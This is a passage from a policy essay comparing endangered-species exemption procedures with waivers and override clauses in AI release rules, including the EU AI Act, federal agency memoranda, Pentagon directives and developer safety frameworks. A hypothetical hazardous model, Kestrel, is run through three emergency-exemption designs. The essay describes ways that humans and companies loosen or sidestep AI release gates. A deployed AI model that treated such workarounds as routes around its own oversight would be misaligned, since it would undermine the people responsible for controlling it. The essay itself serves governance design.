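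Like the Tellico law, Beyer's bill would replace the committee's decision with Congress's own, but it is harder to enact. Duncan needed a majority in each chamber and a President willing to sign, whereas Beyer needs the President to sign a bill cancelling an exemption that six of the President's own officials granted, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the exemption stays in force, and companies continue to buy leases and drill under it.

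### Whether Congress is a better place to decide

There is a good argument that a special law is the most legitimate override. Congress wrote the no-jeopardy rule, and in the snail darter case Chief Justice Burger left it to elected officials to decide whether a dam was worth the loss of a species. Voters can remove a senator who decides badly, but not a committee member such as the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate voted on Tellico twice and recorded how each senator voted. A law for one dam also leaves the rule intact for every other project, whereas a new definition of jeopardy changes it for all of them.

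The way Congress has passed these laws weakens the argument. Congress attached the Tellico, 1989 and 1995 provisions to spending bills. A member who disliked the 1995 timber provision could oppose the final bill only by voting against disaster relief. The REAL ID Act became law as part of an emergency bill that funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and tsunami relief. The Senate passed that bill 100 to 0, so voters could not tell from the vote which senators wanted one official to be able to waive every law on the border. None of these procedures required a comparison of alternatives like the committee's. The Tellico votes were in one sense more accountable than the committee's, because the people voting had to face elections, but they were less informed.

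Only Tellico plainly fits the opposite view, that a committee which refuses too much will drive applicants to Congress. Nobody had applied for an exemption at Mount Graham, and the existence of an alternative would probably have ruled one out anyway. The 1989 timber provision overrode laws that the committee has no power over, as do most border waivers. A quicker and more generous committee would not have satisfied people who also wanted to be free of environmental review, contracting rules and lawsuits. The Oregon dispute gives the view some support, since the request for an exemption came after the special law had expired, but the owl's listing in 1990 would explain the timing just as well.

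So the committee's strictness seems to have caused few of these workarounds, but they limit what strictness can achieve, because a refusal lasts only until the project's supporters can win somewhere else. At Tellico that took eight months and several votes, one of which the supporters lost. Congress has probably passed so few laws of this kind because each one needs a new majority. The border waiver needed a majority only once, in 2005, and has since allowed dozens of overrides.

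For an AI release gate, this makes standing waivers in other laws a bigger danger than occasional overrides by the legislature. Suppose a statute on military data centers lets a defense minister waive all legal requirements that would delay them. The minister could use that power to deploy a model there that had failed its safety checks, even if nobody considered safety checks when the statute passed. The law that creates the gate could provide that a general waiver doesn't apply to the gate unless it names the gate. A later legislature could still repeal that protection, but its members would have to vote on text that mentions the gate.

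## Overrides already written into AI release rules

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get official approval before releasing a new general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rules closest to an AI release gate cover narrower uses, have not started to apply, or depend on promises.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
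|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI that federal agencies use | In force; binds the agencies |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | In force; binds the department |
| Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord | The most capable ("frontier") models | Voluntary, with no gate |
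| Developers' own safety frameworks | Each company's frontier models | Voluntary, with some legal weight in California |

### Europe's exception started before its rule

The AI Act regulates AI systems mostly based on what people use them for. A system counts as high-risk if, for instance, an employer uses it to rank job applicants or an ambulance service uses it to decide which emergency calls to answer first. Before selling such a system, its provider will have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's standards on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For many uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

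Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national regulator allow a specific system into use in its own country before the provider has finished the assessment (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 46*). This requires a justified request and an exceptional reason of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

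The regulator must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive standards. This makes Article 46 much narrower than an exemption from the Endangered Species Committee, because it only lets a provider complete its proof of compliance late and doesn't let the regulator permit a system it thinks is unsafe. But the regulator has to judge compliance without the finished assessment it would normally use, and in a hurry it will probably have to rely on the provider's own documents.

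If public security urgently requires it, or someone's life is in imminent danger, police and civil protection authorities can even start using a system before asking for permission, as long as they ask during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. For example, an ambulance service overwhelmed by an earthquake might use an unassessed system to rank its emergency calls. If the regulator refused permission a week later, the service would have to stop using the system and delete the rankings, but it would already have sent ambulances based on them.

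The regulator must tell the European Commission and the other EU countries about each permission, although it can withhold sensitive police data. If nobody objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the permission breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. The regulator must withdraw any permission the Commission rejects. Article 46 doesn't give the people affected by the system a chance to object, and it doesn't require anyone to tell them about the permission.

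The exception in Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main rule does not apply yet. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which classify the systems, set the standards and impose duties on providers. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 46 kept its original date because it is in Section 5, as the layout in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems* shows. Regulators can therefore already grant permission under Article 46, but nobody will need it until December 2027.

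The postponement freed far more systems from the gate than Article 46 is ever likely to. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and gave every provider of AI for hiring, policing and similar uses another 16 months. The European Union had a respectable reason, since the technical standards for companies were late and many countries had not set up their regulators. But some of the relief is permanent, because a provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without an assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that finishes a hiring tool in November 2027 therefore has a strong reason to sell the first copy that month. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

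None of this is a release gate for the models that worry AI safety researchers most. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release them. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

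### What the White House has asked for

The US government has deliberately avoided creating a gate. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers of those models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

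The order doesn't say what should happen if the tests go badly, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that dislikes the government's findings can release the model anyway, so it doesn't need an exception. The government can pressure companies in other ways, as its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk showed, but the order doesn't add to them.

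The length of the review mattered even though it was voluntary, because a delay costs money when a rival may release first. An earlier draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies had separately agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI center evaluate early versions of their models.

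The detailed framework behind the order was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it. If officials and developers have an understanding about holding back a model that does badly, the public cannot know its terms or how the parties might set it aside.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, also contains no gate. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is the President's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, an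 internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

Each layer is meant to find problems and get them fixed, but the accord doesn't require a company to fix them before releasing a model. A company could learn from its auditor that a safeguard had failed, release the model, and repair the safeguard a month later without violating the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start."

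The accord could still lead to a release gate. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it allows for turning the measures into law at some point, and Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Mascellino reports that the companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, which could one day include a test that a model must pass before release.

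### Waivers in federal agencies

The US government is stricter about its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public, for example by helping to decide who gets a benefit. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). Agencies have to stop using a system that doesn't comply. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system.

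According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices after determining in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical work. The first ground is sensible. A hospital's AI system for spotting sepsis may save more lives if doctors can use it during the extra month of testing. The second ground is much looser and resembles the "practicable" wording that Senator Stennis failed to restore to the Endangered Species Act in 1978.

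The officer who grants the waiver is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and OMB has the same officer oversee compliance. This is a greater conflict of interest than the Secretary of the Interior's in the threshold test, because the committee still has to vote after the Secretary decides. The only check on the officer's waivers is that agencies must track them, report them to OMB and disclose them to the public.

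Nobody has published a government-wide count of waivers, but the number seems tiny. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reviewed agencies' lists of AI uses and found that most don't mention waivers. The Energy Department, one of the few agencies with a waiver in effect, had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons from past work. The department doesn't class the tool as high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

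A waiver requires one official and a written explanation, far less than the committee's 280-day process. If the burden of asking limited requests, agencies should have asked for many waivers. One reason they didn't may be that most of the AI uses on their lists were still pilots or had not started. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common.

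Agencies could also take the easier route of deciding that a system isn't high-impact, after which the safeguards no longer apply and there is no waiver to disclose. When the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* found that some had finished the work, including the Labor Department and NASA, a few seemed to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified some of their uses.

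An agency may reclassify a system honestly, having been too cautious at first. But a wrong reclassification, like a wildlife agency's mistaken finding of no jeopardy, removes the need for an override. Agencies also vary widely in how they disclose high-impact uses, according to FedScoop, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a correction from an evasion. Waiver counts mean little without a count of the systems removed from the high-impact category.

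### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's board for removing barriers

The Defense Department has had a gate since 2012 for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Some weapons don't need this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

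The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need," but can't waive the legal review of whether the weapon complies with the laws of war. This waiver provision is better drafted than the security clause that Defense Secretary Hegseth used for the Gulf of Mexico, because it requires urgency and always keeps the legal review. It is weaker on publicity, because the department doesn't have to publish its waivers, although Congress has asked for regular reports on which autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

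In January 2026, Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any of the department's requirements that don't come from a statute, including rules on testing, certification and permission to connect software to military networks. The strategy aims to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it treats moving too slowly as a bigger danger than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend).

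There is a reasonable case for such a board because large organizations accumulate rules that no longer protect anyone, and a model may be obsolete before an 18-month software approval is finished. But the tests that delay a model might also show that it is unsafe, and the board's purpose is to remove delays. The committee's members must find that there is no reasonable alternative before they grant an exemption, and the board has no equivalent requirement.

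Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the review of autonomous weapons too. That would bypass the Deputy Secretary and the urgency test. The strategy doesn't address this, and the department may not read the board's powers so broadly. The border waiver carries much the same risk.

### The developers' own frameworks

The gates that matter most in practice for frontier models are the ones developers wrote for themselves. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began from a similar idea. The company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model has one, the company must have suitable safeguards before releasing it, such as filters that block dangerous answers or security that stops thieves from copying the model.

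Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. So the company's leaders can release a model against the group's advice, and the framework doesn't require them to tell the public. A board committee can reverse their decision.

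OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with a dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

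Those are real conditions, and the public announcement is more than the Pentagon requires of itself. The reasoning behind the clause is also partly right, because a safeguard on one model achieves less if criminals can use another model that has none. But the clause ties OpenAI's gate to the least careful developer in the field. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the first reckless release creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe and each later one adds half a percentage point. Each later developer can say its own addition is small, but after four of them the chance has doubled to 4 percent.

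The Fish and Wildlife Service also had to consider harm from several sources at Grayrocks, and it judged the dam by its combined effect with the other water projects. Under the rival clause, the harm other developers cause is instead a reason to allow more harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptably low. Under the September 2025 version, the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger levels only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework has no separate procedure for exceptions, but because the company both writes and judges the safety case, it would be hard to tell an exception from a generous reading. If a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with, the company aims to inform the relevant governments. In the February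 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once had the firmest gate. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. If a rival raced ahead without safeguards, however, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, provided it also acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the promise to pause conditional. According to TIME's report, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the company will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Otherwise it promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also publishes regular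 reports on its models' risks, which give outsiders more to criticize than a statement that a model passed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises binding only one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the world may well be worse off. But in a close race nobody has a clear lead, so the promise to delay lapses just when commercial pressure to release is strongest.

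### How the overrides compare

The last row gives the committee's ordinary route as a yardstick.

| Override | Who decides | What they must find | What they disclose | How long it lasts | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | National regulator; emergency services can act first | An exceptional public need, and that the system meets the Act's standards | Notice to the Commission and other EU countries | While the provider finishes the assessment | The Commission and other EU countries, within 15 days |
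| Federal agencies, M-25-21 | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The safeguard would add risk or block critical work | Report to OMB and public notice | Until the officer revokes it | No stated route |
| Autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | Nothing to the public | No stated limit | No stated route |
| Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board | The board | No stated test | Nothing to the public | No stated limit | No stated route |
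| Executive order and White House accord | The developer, since there is no gate | Nothing | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Company leaders | No clear lead over rivals, or no significant risk of catastrophe | Regular risk reports | Until circumstances or the policy change | Nobody outside the company |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leaders | A rival has released without comparable safeguards, and lowering OpenAI's adds little risk | A public announcement | No stated limit | A committee of the board |
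| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal governance body | The safety case is adequate | Possible notice to governments | No stated limit | Nobody outside the company |
| Endangered Species Committee | Five of seven members | No reasonable alternative, clearly greater benefits, wider significance | Application, hearing, votes and reasons | Normally permanent | Anyone with standing, in a federal appeals court |

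Only the EU gives an outside body a fixed period to object and the power to cancel the override. In the other AI rows, most of the people who decide work for the organization that wants to use or sell the model. The committee had a milder version of this problem in 1992. The Interior Department both asked for the timber exemption and chaired the vote, but two members from outside the department could still vote no in public.

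The AI rules could be better than the Endangered Species Act at limiting how long an exemption lasts. Permission under Article 46 ends when the assessment does, which suits a fast-moving technology, and an agency's Chief AI Officer can revoke a waiver at any time. But ending a permission does not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Rewriting the rule instead

Developers have changed their frameworks more visibly than they have used the exceptions in them. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been reasonable, since an employee with trusted access is about the hardest thief to stop. But because Anthropic made the change before the release, it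 never had to say whether it would have met the older version, as it would have if it had applied for an exception.

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed mass persuasion from the dangers that could block a release and left it to the company's ordinary usage rules. The change applied to all models at once, so nobody had to find that a particular persuasive model was worth the risk.

A developer can also reinterpret a rule without changing its text. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

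That dispute had legal stakes because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't say what the framework must forbid. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. So a company that wants to do something its framework forbids can change the framework first and explain the change, rather than risk a fine.

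## How an exemption committee would handle an AI release

A company that can rewrite its own safety framework has little use for an exemption committee. A committee would matter only if developers couldn't change the gate themselves, for example because Congress had written it into a statute. Nobody appears to have proposed such a committee for AI, and no AI proposal seems to name the Endangered Species Committee as a model. The closest proposals are several bills that would let an official waive a rule, and a larger group that addresses when the government may stop a model.

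### Waivers and stop orders before Congress

The widest waiver is in the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let companies apply for "a temporary waiver or modification" of federal rules to test AI products or offer them to consumers for a time. The director of the White House science office would run the program. According to Lawfare, the waivers could cover almost any agency regulation but not a federal statute, a state law or a consumer's right to sue. They could therefore override a release gate that an agency had created by regulation, but not one in a statute.

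According to the law firm Steptoe, the bill expressly allows officials to revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its terms. That would be a bad rule for AI releases. If officials learned that a model was far more dangerous than they had believed, they would have no clear power to revoke the waiver of a company that had followed the terms.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has proposed something closer to a species exemption. Her *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in March, would bar the Defense Department from using lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for a single system for up to a year at a time. To do so, the Secretary would have to personally sign a written certification that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver, and that the system is no more likely than trained human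 operators to do something its commander didn't intend. Congress would receive the certification within five days, along with the test results and the intended time and place of use.

The comparison with human operators is the best part of the bill, because testers can check it. The bill also allows no waiver of its other two bans, on using AI to launch nuclear weapons and on monitoring people in the United States without a specific legal basis. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June would require less of the Secretary, who could waive a similar ban after determining that an imminent threat to national security made the waiver necessary.

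Responsible Statecraft reports that Slotkin expected the annual defense bill to include her text. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead mostly followed a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Most proposals for frontier models concern the opposite power, to stop a model already in use or about to be. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would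 receive every order.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gives lawmakers a list of ways to block unsafe models. One is to require the agency to sue for a court order, with temporary emergency powers that lapse unless a court upholds them. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, couldn't block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, so an exemption committee would have nothing to override.

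The government has already stopped a model without a law of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. By the next day, the company had turned off both models for every customer, according to the Miami Herald.

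The libertarian Cato Institute sees a risk that officials would use powers like this to retaliate, because an AI model can produce expression they dislike. Exemptions create the reverse risk, that officials could leave a strict gate in place for most companies and exempt the ones they favor. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to treat models of equal ability alike, and an exemption law would need a similar rule.

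These stop orders are useful models for an exemption because they expire and someone has to defend them afterwards. An exemption needs those limits more than a stop order does, because a committee that mistakenly lets a company publish a dangerous model can't correct the error. If the Secretary of Commerce stops a safe model by mistake, the developer loses some weeks of business and then turns the model back on.

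### An invented emergency

Suppose a law forbids anyone to release or use an AI model that has failed a hazard evaluation. A new model called Kestrel fails because people with no hacking experience used it to attempt 100 attacks on imitation networks and succeeded nine times, when the law allows only one success.

Soon afterwards, attackers begin exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that controls electricity substations, and the President declares a cyber emergency. Kestrel is very good at finding and repairing flaws like this. The government's cyber defense agency wants to install a copy at each of 400 power companies, because many control rooms have no internet connection. The software's maker expects to finish its own repair in 45 days. The agency asks for an exemption on day 0.

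### With the species calendar and findings unchanged

Even if the agency files a complete application on day 0, the committee may not answer until day 190, 145 days after the software maker's repair. An agency that took the full 90 days allowed for applying might not get an answer until day 280.

Five of the seven votes must be in favor. Because the emergency is nationwide, members from all 50 states share one of the seven.

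The required findings work much better here than the timetable. The committee must refuse an exemption if a reasonable and prudent alternative exists, and this case has an obvious one. The agency could keep Kestrel on its own servers, examine the substation software there, and send engineers out with the finished repairs. This would take more staff and perhaps a few more days, but it would avoid making 400 copies of Kestrel.

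The number of copies matters a great deal. If each copy has a probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* copies leaks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 400 copies and a 1 percent chance of a leak at each company, the chance of at least one leak is about 98 percent. If the chance at each company is only one in a thousand, the overall chance is still about 33 percent. One leak is enough, because whoever gets the copy can publish it. MIRI's *NTIA response* (2024), from a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, says that people can extend a model's abilities after its release in ways that are hard to predict. The nine successes in the test may therefore understate what a leaked Kestrel could do. An ordinary hearing would probably reveal all of this, but it would take place after the emergency.

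The public hearing would also reveal information that attackers could use. Witnesses would have to explain which substations are vulnerable and how Kestrel helped beginners break into networks. Species hearings seldom have this problem, although officials sometimes hide the exact location of a rare plant or nest from collectors.

Any biologist can gather evidence about a rare fish by searching a public river, but outside researchers can study an unreleased model only if the developer or the government allows it. A judge could order the developer to hand over test records, but the opponents' experts would also need to run Kestrel themselves on a secure network, perhaps with its safeguards off.

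The model may also be out of date by the time the committee votes. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos in early April 2026 and released Fable 5 about nine weeks later. At that pace, a developer could replace Kestrel about three times in 190 days. The committee would then have to decide on a model that was no longer wanted, or stretch its decision to cover a newer one that nobody had discussed at the hearing.

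The delay could even lead a court to strike down the gate itself if the applicant were a developer. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), an analysis of American law, argues that restricting a model's open release would be a prior restraint, meaning that officials block expression before it happens. It also argues that a regulator in this field has to be fast. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide quickly and that the exhibitor must get a prompt ruling from a court. A judge who applied that standard to AI models would be unlikely to accept a 190-day wait.

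Nobody has used Kestrel before the committee votes, so there is nothing to undo at that point. If the committee approves the 400 copies, both the exemption and the copies are permanent.

### With one official and the Gulf dates

Suppose the law also has a security clause like the one the government used for the Gulf of Mexico. The Secretary of Defense signs a finding on day 0, and the committee grants the exemption on day 18.

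This leaves 27 days in which Kestrel could help before the software maker's repair arrives, so the clause is useful. But the 18 days don't include preparation. In the Gulf case, officials worked for nearly seven weeks before the Secretary signed. If preparation took as long here, the exemption would come on day 64, after the repair. Officials in a real emergency would probably hurry, and the clause sets no minimum time, so it would let them finish in much less than 18 days.

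Only the Secretary has to be persuaded, because the six or seven people who vote cannot lawfully refuse. Nobody has to compare the 400 copies with the safer plan of running Kestrel on the agency's servers. If the Secretary follows the Gulf example, the public learns the reasons on the day of the vote. The finding might not name Kestrel. The Gulf order covered an entire industry, and a similar one could exempt every AI model used to defend critical infrastructure, for as long as that activity continues.

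A court could still overturn the exemption, but the Gulf lawsuits show how slow that remedy can be. On 23 November 2026, 237 days after the committee's vote, a judge dismissed a conservation coalition's challenge because it belonged in a federal appeals court, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the exemption was lawful. In the Kestrel case, 400 copies would have been in use for most of that time. A court could order the power companies to delete them, and most would obey, but the order would not remove any copy already stolen.

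### With a limited security clause

A third version of the law keeps the quick decision but puts five limits on it. Here is how it would work for Kestrel.

On day 1, the Secretary signs a finding limited to one version of Kestrel and one use, repairing substation software. The agency may start using the model immediately, but only on government servers where it can switch the model off. Anyone who wants to distribute copies has to go through the ordinary release process.

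The committee votes by day 4, and this time the members may refuse the exemption. The President can dismiss four of the seven members. An exemption needs five votes, so at least one of the other three has to agree. If the exemption fails, the agency switches Kestrel off that day.

By day 7, the agency gives a court the complete record, including the classified parts. Lawyers with security clearance argue against the exemption in a closed courtroom, and the judge can narrow or end it.

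The permission expires on day 14 unless the legislature renews it. A full hearing on the original decision opens by day 30 and finishes by day 74. The judge holds the sessions that deal with secrets in private and publishes a version of the report that leaves the secrets out.

The independent seats would be hard to create in the United States. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't appoint officials who carry out federal law, and more recent decisions have made it harder to shield officials from dismissal. Congress could get a similar effect by requiring a judge's approval instead, as it already does for secret surveillance. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize some surveillance first, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

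The later hearing is the limit most likely to be neglected. By day 74 the software maker's repair has been available for a month, and the officials involved have other work to do. A simple remedy is to refuse the agency another quick exemption until it has completed the hearing on the last one. This would give the agency a reason to finish and the next committee a record of what went wrong.

The limits also reduce what Kestrel can do, since engineers must carry each repair to a control room. That might be unworkable if the 400 companies all used different software, and the agency would have good reason to want local copies but no quick way to get them. The clause is limited despite this drawback because providing local copies can't be undone.

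### Rising majorities for renewal

The renewal rule comes from *The Emergency Constitution*, by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004). Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman wanted governments to have a temporary power to detain suspects without the usual evidence, but to be unable to keep it.

In Ackerman's plan, the executive acts alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks at most if it isn't. The legislature can then extend the emergency for two or three months by a simple majority. Extending it for another two months requires a 60 percent vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. The table applies this schedule to Kestrel, assuming that the executive acts alone for two weeks and the first extension lasts two months.

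| Days | Share of votes needed | Senate (100) | House (435) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | None | – | – |
| 14–74 | Simple majority | 51 | 218 |
| 74–134 | 60 percent | 60 | 261 |
| 134–194 | 70 percent | 70 | 305 |
| After 194, every two months | 80 percent | 80 | 348 |

Kestrel's 45-day emergency would need one renewal, by a simple majority vote. By day 190, when the first decision would be due under the Endangered Species Committee's timetable, the agency would need the support of 70 senators to keep using the model.

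Ackerman gives several reasons for requiring a larger majority at each vote. Each vote forces a public debate about whether the emergency is still real. The opposition gains a veto, so the government can't easily use the emergency as an election issue. Officials who know they will need the other party's votes are likely to use their powers more carefully. Legislators who voted yes in the first frightened weeks can also change their minds respectably, by saying that they supported the measure twice and that enough is enough.

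By contrast, Ackerman notes, Israel's legislature can renew an emergency indefinitely by simple majority, a year at a time. In ancient Rome, a dictator served a nonrenewable term of at most six months, and the official who appointed him couldn't choose himself. The Gulf exemption had no such separation, since the Secretary of the Interior voted for an exemption that the Interior Department needed.

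To deal with secrecy, Ackerman's plan would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and require the government to show those committees every document immediately. The committees would decide what the public could see. This would show Kestrel's test results to people with some reason to look for problems in them, without publishing instructions for an attack.

A developer could try to get around the rising majorities by releasing a new version every two months and requesting a fresh exemption each time. Limiting each exemption to a single version is otherwise sensible, but it makes this easier. Ackerman addresses a similar trick in his proposal for emergencies: after one ends, the majority needed to declare another falls only gradually, at the pace it rose. An AI law could apply the same rule to a model's use rather than its version, so that a request to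 use Kestrel's successor on substations would start at the majority Kestrel had reached.

The rising majorities only work if the agency has kept control of the model, because a copied model can't be retrieved the way detainees can be released when a government loses a vote on detention. In a long and real crisis, 21 senators could also shut down a model that most people needed. And Congress can't vote every two months on dozens of models, so the method suits rare emergencies rather than routine waivers.

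### The three versions compared

| | Species calendar | Security clause, Gulf dates | Limited clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until use begins | Up to 190, or 280 if the agency applies late | 18 after the finding | 1 |
| Who must agree | Five of seven members, after a hearing | The Secretary of Defense | The Secretary, then five of seven members by day 4; the legislature after day 14; a judge can end it |
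| What the public learns | Almost everything, before the vote | The finding, on the day of the vote | The model, use, votes and expiry date at once; a hearing report later |
| Who sees the secret evidence | There is no closed record | The Secretary's staff | The committee, a court and opposition-led oversight committees |
| What officials can undo | Everything before the vote; afterwards, not the copies | The permission, if a court rules in time, but not the copies | Kestrel's access, within a day |

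The last entry needs a qualification. Commerce's order against Fable 5 showed that a company can withdraw a model within a day when it runs on the company's own servers. But withdrawal can be clumsy, since the order covered foreign nationals and, by Cato's account, Anthropic had no practical way to separate them from everyone else. Also, if an agency employee had taken home an attack program written with Kestrel, switching Kestrel off wouldn't delete the program.

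### Internal use and frequent requests

The agency may find it easier to ask Kestrel's developer to run the model in-house and deliver only the repairs than to seek an exemption. A gate that covers only release would not apply, because nobody outside the company would have access to the model.

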